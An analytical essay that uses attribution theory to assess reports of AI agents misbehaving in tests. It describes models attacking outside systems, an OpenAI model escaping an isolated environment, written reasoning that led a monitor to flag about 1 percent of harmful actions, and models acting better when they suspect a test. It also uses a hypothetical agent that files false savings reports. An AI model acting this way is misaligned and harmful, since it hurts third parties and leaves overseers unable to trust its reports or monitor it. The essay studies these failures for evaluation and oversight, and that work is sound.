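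Each of these rates applies only to the test that produced it. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33 percent of Anthropic's runs but attempted delivery in 0.3 percent of the institute's. The two tests counted different acts, and Anthropic's used an AI auditor that tried to draw out misconduct. Identical rates can also have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero in the institute's scenarios, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate might be higher where attacking is easier.

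Anthropic also ran each model from the decisive moments in the three incidents. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23 percent of reruns from the point where it had committed to its package, while Opus 5 declined in all of them. But when the rerun began after the research model had started attacking its target's neighbours, Mythos 5 declined in about 38 percent of reruns and Opus 5 almost never did. Which model declined more often therefore depended on the situation. The comparisons are also biased against the model from the original incident, since Anthropic chose each moment because that model had misbehaved there.

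A comparison between versions of Mythos 5 gives better evidence that training contributed. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for accepting legitimate obstacles and another without them. It released the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it more usable. Later, Anthropic trained an unfinished version with a wider set of such exercises and tested it on 12 scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause.

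OpenAI, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so access left open by accident cannot explain that case. The incidents across developers are still not independent observations, because developers train models in overlapping ways and cyber tests involve asking models to attack things.

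Irregular built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents, but the institute ran its own tests and intentionally allowed internet access. Mythos 5 misbehaved in both settings, so its misconduct did not require Irregular's misconfiguration. Meta's incident also arose in a test by an outside supplier. If Irregular built the tests at Meta or Google, those cases would be less useful for telling whether the models or the test environment caused the misconduct.

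Simon Willison attributed the attacks in the institute's case to the situation, writing on his weblog that they were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. The institute accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. These conditions help explain why attacks were possible, but models facing the same challenge seldom carried them out.

### The missing record of ordinary work

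Almost all this evidence comes from tests. A company deciding whether to employ Mythos 5 would want to know how often it does comparable things in ordinary jobs, with its usual safeguards and no instruction to attack anyone. Neither investigation measured that, and it is the most important of the empty cells in Kelley's cube. Anthropic believes the conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, but this is a forecast.

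Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of similar incidents and found no others as severe as the four it already knew about. Most of the transcripts came from tests, training and other internal activity. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it might miss a false savings report.

Automated monitoring could supply a record of ordinary work, but a model's biased reasoning can make that record inaccurate. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning made them look permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A manager who relied on the first figure would wrongly conclude that the model had behaved well.

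The comparison also lacks human testers. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised from the difficulty of publishing the package that this was no longer an exercise, but it did not test people in the same way. Doing so would show how reasonable the models' mistake was.

Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can question Anthropic's staff and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which may help fill some of these gaps. The institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Neither Anthropic's September assessment nor the institute's October report includes findings from these reviews.

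### Test recognition

Even a full set of tests can give a false record if models notice or suspect that they are being tested (test recognition). In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. This suspicion was especially common in scenarios involving shutdown or unethical information, where an accurate record matters most.

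Suppose two models would each attack in 60 percent of runs if they suspected nothing and in none if they suspected a test of their conduct. The older model suspects a test 5 percent of the time and the newer one 90 percent. Testers will see attack rates of 57 percent for the older model and 6 percent for the newer one, and conclude that the newer model is far safer. In real work that arouses no suspicion, both will attack 60 percent of the time.

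Test recognition affects all three of Kelley's patterns. Consensus looks low in the example because the models differ in their ability to recognise a test, although they have the same disposition. Distinctiveness will look high if one simulated job is convincing and another is not, even if the jobs themselves make no difference to behaviour. Consistency will look perfect if a model recognises the same test every time and behaves well, so even a thousand clean reruns will not show how it behaves when it believes the job is real.

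The institute's results may contain this error. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training. Anthropic's experiment with extra training exercises suggests that training can help, but Anthropic tested the resulting models in simulations too.

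A model may suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so testers who discard every run in which a model mentions a test may still keep runs in which it suspected one. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified the evaluation as an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of suspicion during the task could be well below 45 percent but still far above 2 percent.

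Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its examiners are judging its conduct may hold back and seem safer than it is, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nobody can get hurt. In 89 percent of the institute's runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated, and it was right. Its 32 percent rate of attempted attacks could therefore be higher than its rate on a real network would be.

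### Performed misconduct

A model that recognises a test might also misbehave because it thinks it is supposed to. Designers of capture-the-flag exercises plant weaknesses, so a model may take any weakness it finds as the intended route. When the institute asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 34 percent of its answers that the exercise's designers must control him because the exercise had to be solvable. The argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

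Some results fit this hypothesis. In Anthropic's reenactment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 never did severe harm while saying that both the systems and the people were real. Harm done in a setting known to be simulated does not show that a model would do the same in a real one.

The institute's interviews fit less well with the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the exercise called for it. A model that believed this should have said that the attack was in scope, but Mythos 5 kept attacking in conditions where, if asked, it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The institute instead suspects motivated reasoning, in which the model's drive to finish the task shapes what it concludes from the evidence. All the clearly invalid arguments the institute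 identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. However, a model could also treat the interview as a second test with a different expected answer.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the model both an easy, permitted route to the flag and an obvious opportunity to attack an outsider. A model driven to finish the task should take the permitted route. If it attacks anyway, performance becomes a better explanation, and attack rates from such exercises would be a poor guide to its behaviour in an ordinary job.

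Misconduct that a model acts out because it thinks it is being tested would still be a fault if the model cannot reliably tell a test from real work. Mythos 5 described a simulation in its reasoning, but its package ran on real systems. Models also make such statements outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 percent for these statements in the company's internal deployment traffic. That figure does not show how often misconduct followed, but it means that a purchasing agent could decide during a real quarter that its accounts were invented.

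## How supervisors and the public explain failures by people and machines

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had full transcripts of their incidents and could rerun them. Most supervisors have far less information when they explain a failure, and the public usually has only a news story. In 1979 the management researchers Green and Mitchell proposed that supervisors use Kelley's three patterns to find the cause of poor work, then choose a response that fits the cause. *The Effects of Sex of the Leader, Sex of the Subordinate* (Dobbins, 1983) describes their model, which takes four possible causes from the psychologist Bernard Weiner.

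| Supposed cause | Where it lies | Does it last? | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Worker | Yes | Training |
| Lack of effort | Worker | No | Reprimand or docked pay |
| Difficult task | Situation | Yes | Redesigning the job |
| Bad luck | Situation | No | Sympathy and another try |

Effort is hard to place in this table. *Supervisors' Responses to Employees' Poor Performance* (Blanco, 1987) repeats a doubt that Mitchell and his colleagues had raised themselves: a worker may make little effort because he is tired today or because he is lazy. The four causes also fit the purchasing agent's missed target better than its false report, since neither weak ability nor low effort explains why it did not disclose the older prices.

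Mitchell and Wood tested the model in 1980 by giving 23 nursing supervisors six written descriptions of poor performance by subordinates. The supervisors blamed the subordinate when he or she also did badly at other tasks and had made similar mistakes before, and colleagues seldom made them. They blamed something outside the subordinate when he or she did well at other tasks and had done this one well before, and colleagues also had trouble with it.

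These answers agree with Kelley's model, but in each case all the information supported a single explanation. Supervisors who ignored the colleagues could have given the same answers, so the result cannot show whether experienced supervisors use consensus more than McArthur's students did.

Other experiments tested how the cause of a failure affects the response to it. Green and Liden described a subordinate who did badly either because materials had not arrived or because he had taken a long lunch. Readers chose harsher responses to the long lunch. However, the story stated the cause, so the experiment shows how people act on an explanation, not how they reach one.

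Supervisors sometimes respond to a failure without trying to explain it. Green and Mitchell expected this where an organisation has a fixed penalty. Blanco describes a study in which university teachers dealt with common problems by applying their own rules, especially when they knew little about the person concerned. Yet Schmidenberg and Cordery (1988), in *The Impact of Causal Attributions on Managers' Responses to Subordinate Poor Performance*, studied managers in a natural setting and found that they did attribute causes to poor performance. A company rule of suspending any AI agent that files a false report could be a sensible precaution, but it would not help the company predict whether the next agent will do the same.

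### Severity, reputation and self-interest

The harm that follows an act can affect a supervisor's response more than the cause of the act does. Trahan (1989), in *Factors Affecting Supervisors' Use of Corrective Actions Following Poor Performance*, asked 103 nursing supervisors in 15 hospitals to describe a real incident and what they had done about it. Their responses were related to the severity of the incident, the cause they saw, disciplinary policy and the influence of senior management. Trahan and Steiner (1994), in *Factors affecting supervisors' use of disciplinary actions following poor performance*, found that the subordinate's work history also mattered, but that severity contributed most to the choice of discipline.

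This evidence is closer to working life than a made-up story, but it depends on memory. A supervisor who punished someone harshly may later recall the incident as worse than it was.

A severe outcome can justify a quick response regardless of its cause, but it is often poor evidence about that cause. Suppose two purchasing agents switch to the older prices in the same way, and both file false reports. One report has no consequences, while the other leads the company to cancel an order and halt a production line. Under Kelley's augmentation rule, the second report is stronger evidence against its agent only if the agent could tell that the line might stop. If the halt was bad luck, both reports are equally good evidence about the models behind them.

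A supervisor's existing view of a worker can also affect how they explain the worker's failures. Sett (1989), in *Effect of Leadership Style & Subordinate's Non-task Achievement on Leader's Attribution*, found that a subordinate's achievements outside work, such as social or cultural ones, had a pronounced effect on how managers explained poor performance and responded to it. The managers also tended to blame the subordinate for failures and aimed their responses more at the subordinate than at the task or surroundings. In an experiment by Dobbins and three colleagues, readers judged someone who had missed a critical deadline. The readers gave more situational explanations and milder responses when that person was a man.

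These studies concern people, but a familiar brand could have a similar effect on judgments of AI workers. A manager may excuse a false report from a model famous for its mathematics, or condemn one from a model that was in the news for hacking. Neither reputation is much evidence of how the model reports a missed savings target.

Blanco complains that most researchers treated supervisors as neutral observers, although a subordinate's failure can damage a supervisor's standing, particularly if it is blamed on something like inadequate training. He cites an experiment by Ilgen, Mitchell and Frederiksen in which supervisors judged poor performers more favourably when supervisor and subordinate depended heavily on each other, though the effect was weak.

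In the purchasing case, the manager who wrote the savings target into the instructions eleven times has a reason to blame the model, while the manager who persuaded the company to buy the model has a reason to blame the instructions. Developers have such interests too. Anthropic was judging its own product when it first attributed its incidents mainly to the test set-up, an explanation it later changed.

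### Dividing the blame between an AI and its user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people judge an AI and a human who both contribute to a harm. They recruited British and American adults online and gave them a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated the AI and Brown separately from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the losses, how much they were to blame, and how well they could have foreseen the result. Participants also judged how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

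In the first experiment, 50 people read about Brown, who asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. They rated the AI higher than Brown for causing the losses (80 against 42), blame (78 against 45) and foresight (68 against 38). They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI than without Brown.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Each person read one of three versions.

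| Version of the story | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Averaged over the three versions, readers rated the AI higher than Brown for causality (73 to 60) but almost the same for blame (65 to 62). They saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hacking, and the AI as the main cause when it chose to hack. Letting the AI choose its goal as well made no reliable difference. Brown still scored 48 for causality in that version, although he had only told the AI about his political plans and that he wanted to raise money for them.

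Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains the reversal. An AI that carries out an order looks like a tool, so people name whoever gave the order. In an earlier experiment with two humans, people mostly named the one who carried out the act, perhaps because a human can refuse.

Reversing the roles supports this explanation. When the AI told a person to hack the bank and the person did it, the person scored about 83 for causality and the AI 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose hacking, the person scored 92 and the AI 25. An AI that had made the same choice scored 80, so these readers saw a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same position. Earlier research is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than humans, and another in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

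The wording of the stories may account for some of the effect. The version with the order calls Brown "a malicious user". The version in which he asks only for money says that the AI "took the initiative" and reached its decision "autonomously". Readers may partly have been repeating judgments already in the text. The wording of a company's incident report can influence readers in the same way. "The agent decided to switch price lists" and "the agent used a price list from its files" could describe the same run, but the first makes the agent sound more responsible.

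Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments changed the story only by splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the language model 69 for causality and the tool 78. They rated Brown 25, while a different group that read about a single AI rated him 51 for the same request. An incident report that lists the model, its tools and the surrounding software separately might draw attention away from the manager who wrote the instructions.

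Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered Brown's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The developer had either ignored worrying safety tests or failed to run them. In the version where the AI chose hacking, readers saw the developer as about as much a cause as the AI, even though the developer was further from the crime. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the fear that autonomous AI will leave people unwilling to hold any human responsible.

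Readers made all these judgments from a single event. They did not learn whether other AIs would have hacked the bank, or what this one did when other users asked for money. The closest they got to a comparison was a remark that millions of people used the AI. The ratings therefore show where people place blame without evidence of consensus or distinctiveness. An investigator could collect that evidence by giving Brown's request to several models in a sealed copy of the bank's network and counting how many attacked it.

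### Seeing character in a scripted machine

If people overlook the situation when they judge each other, they may do the same with machines. Edwards and Edwards (2022) raise this question about robots in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, where "correspondence bias" is another name for the tendency to favour dispositional explanations. In experiments with Pepper, a humanoid robot, observers saw its behaviour as a choice despite the constraints on it. The title of Krämer and Horstmann's experiment on Pepper's pre-programmed behaviour, *I Blame You Anyways!*, describes the same tendency.

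It is harder to say when this is a mistake. If programmers script harsh remarks for Pepper, it will keep making them until someone changes the script, so a person who expects more harshness is right. That person would be wrong to expect Pepper to be harsh under a different script. Similarly, a manager who calls the purchasing agent ruthless could be right about how it will behave next quarter but wrong about how the same model would answer customers' letters.

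People may judge a machine's character by their own luck or skill. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, analysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and advised them whether to wear protective gear, but they could ignore the advice. Its sensor readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so if two people worked with the same version of the robot and one did better, the difference came from their own decisions.

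Even so, people who made more correct decisions thought better of the robot. In the first experiment, 199 people rated its benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. Gurney and colleagues controlled for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. They found that people who made 10 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot about 0.3 points higher on benevolence and 0.2 points higher on integrity. Ratings of its ability showed no reliable difference, but far fewer people had answered all of those questions.

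The experimenters did not assign people to decide well or badly, so some other difference between people might explain part of the link between their decisions and their ratings of the robot. Someone who disliked the robot from the start may have listened less carefully and also rated it lower. If the effect is real, a purchasing agent will seem more honest after a quarter in which suppliers happened to cut their prices, and its manager will be less inclined to check which price list it used.

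### From one system to others

Someone who reads that an AI hacked a bank may conclude that AI systems in general would do the same. In Kelley's terms, they are assuming high consensus without looking at any other system.

A manager can reasonably extend a judgment about one AI agent to other copies of the same model, but the tests described earlier showed large differences between models, even those from the same developer. A manager who assumes that all AI agents hide shortfalls will see no point in trying another model, and could miss one that would have solved the problem.

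Blaming a single brand can do just as much harm. If the role caused the problem, a competitor's model will probably hide its shortfalls too, and the manager may decide that the second brand is also untrustworthy.

### Managers who can rerun the case

Much of this evidence comes from people who read a short account and filled in ratings. They had no stake in the answer and no way to ask for more information. Blanco points out that many researchers used students as supervisors, whereas a real supervisor knows the job and the worker's abilities. Dobbins also thought the written cases could be criticized as artificial, and instead had students supervise an actor doing clerical work.

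Managers of AI workers differ even more from those readers, because they may have complete logs and can run the job again. This should help them, but logs can also mislead. Suppose the purchasing agent's written reasoning includes a remark that nobody will notice the older prices. A manager who reads it may feel no need for further evidence. The remark is good evidence about that run, but the manager cannot learn from it whether the agent does this in 5 percent of runs or in 90, or whether another model would write the same thing.

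A manager can respond to severe harm before deciding what caused it. The company could stop the agent from writing reports on the day the accountant finds the false figure, and run the comparisons afterwards. Someone who neither wrote the instructions nor chose the model should run the comparisons, and whoever judges the resulting reports should see the models only as A and B. Writing down beforehand which results would count against the model and which against the role would also help, because a manager who already blames one can find support in almost any single transcript.
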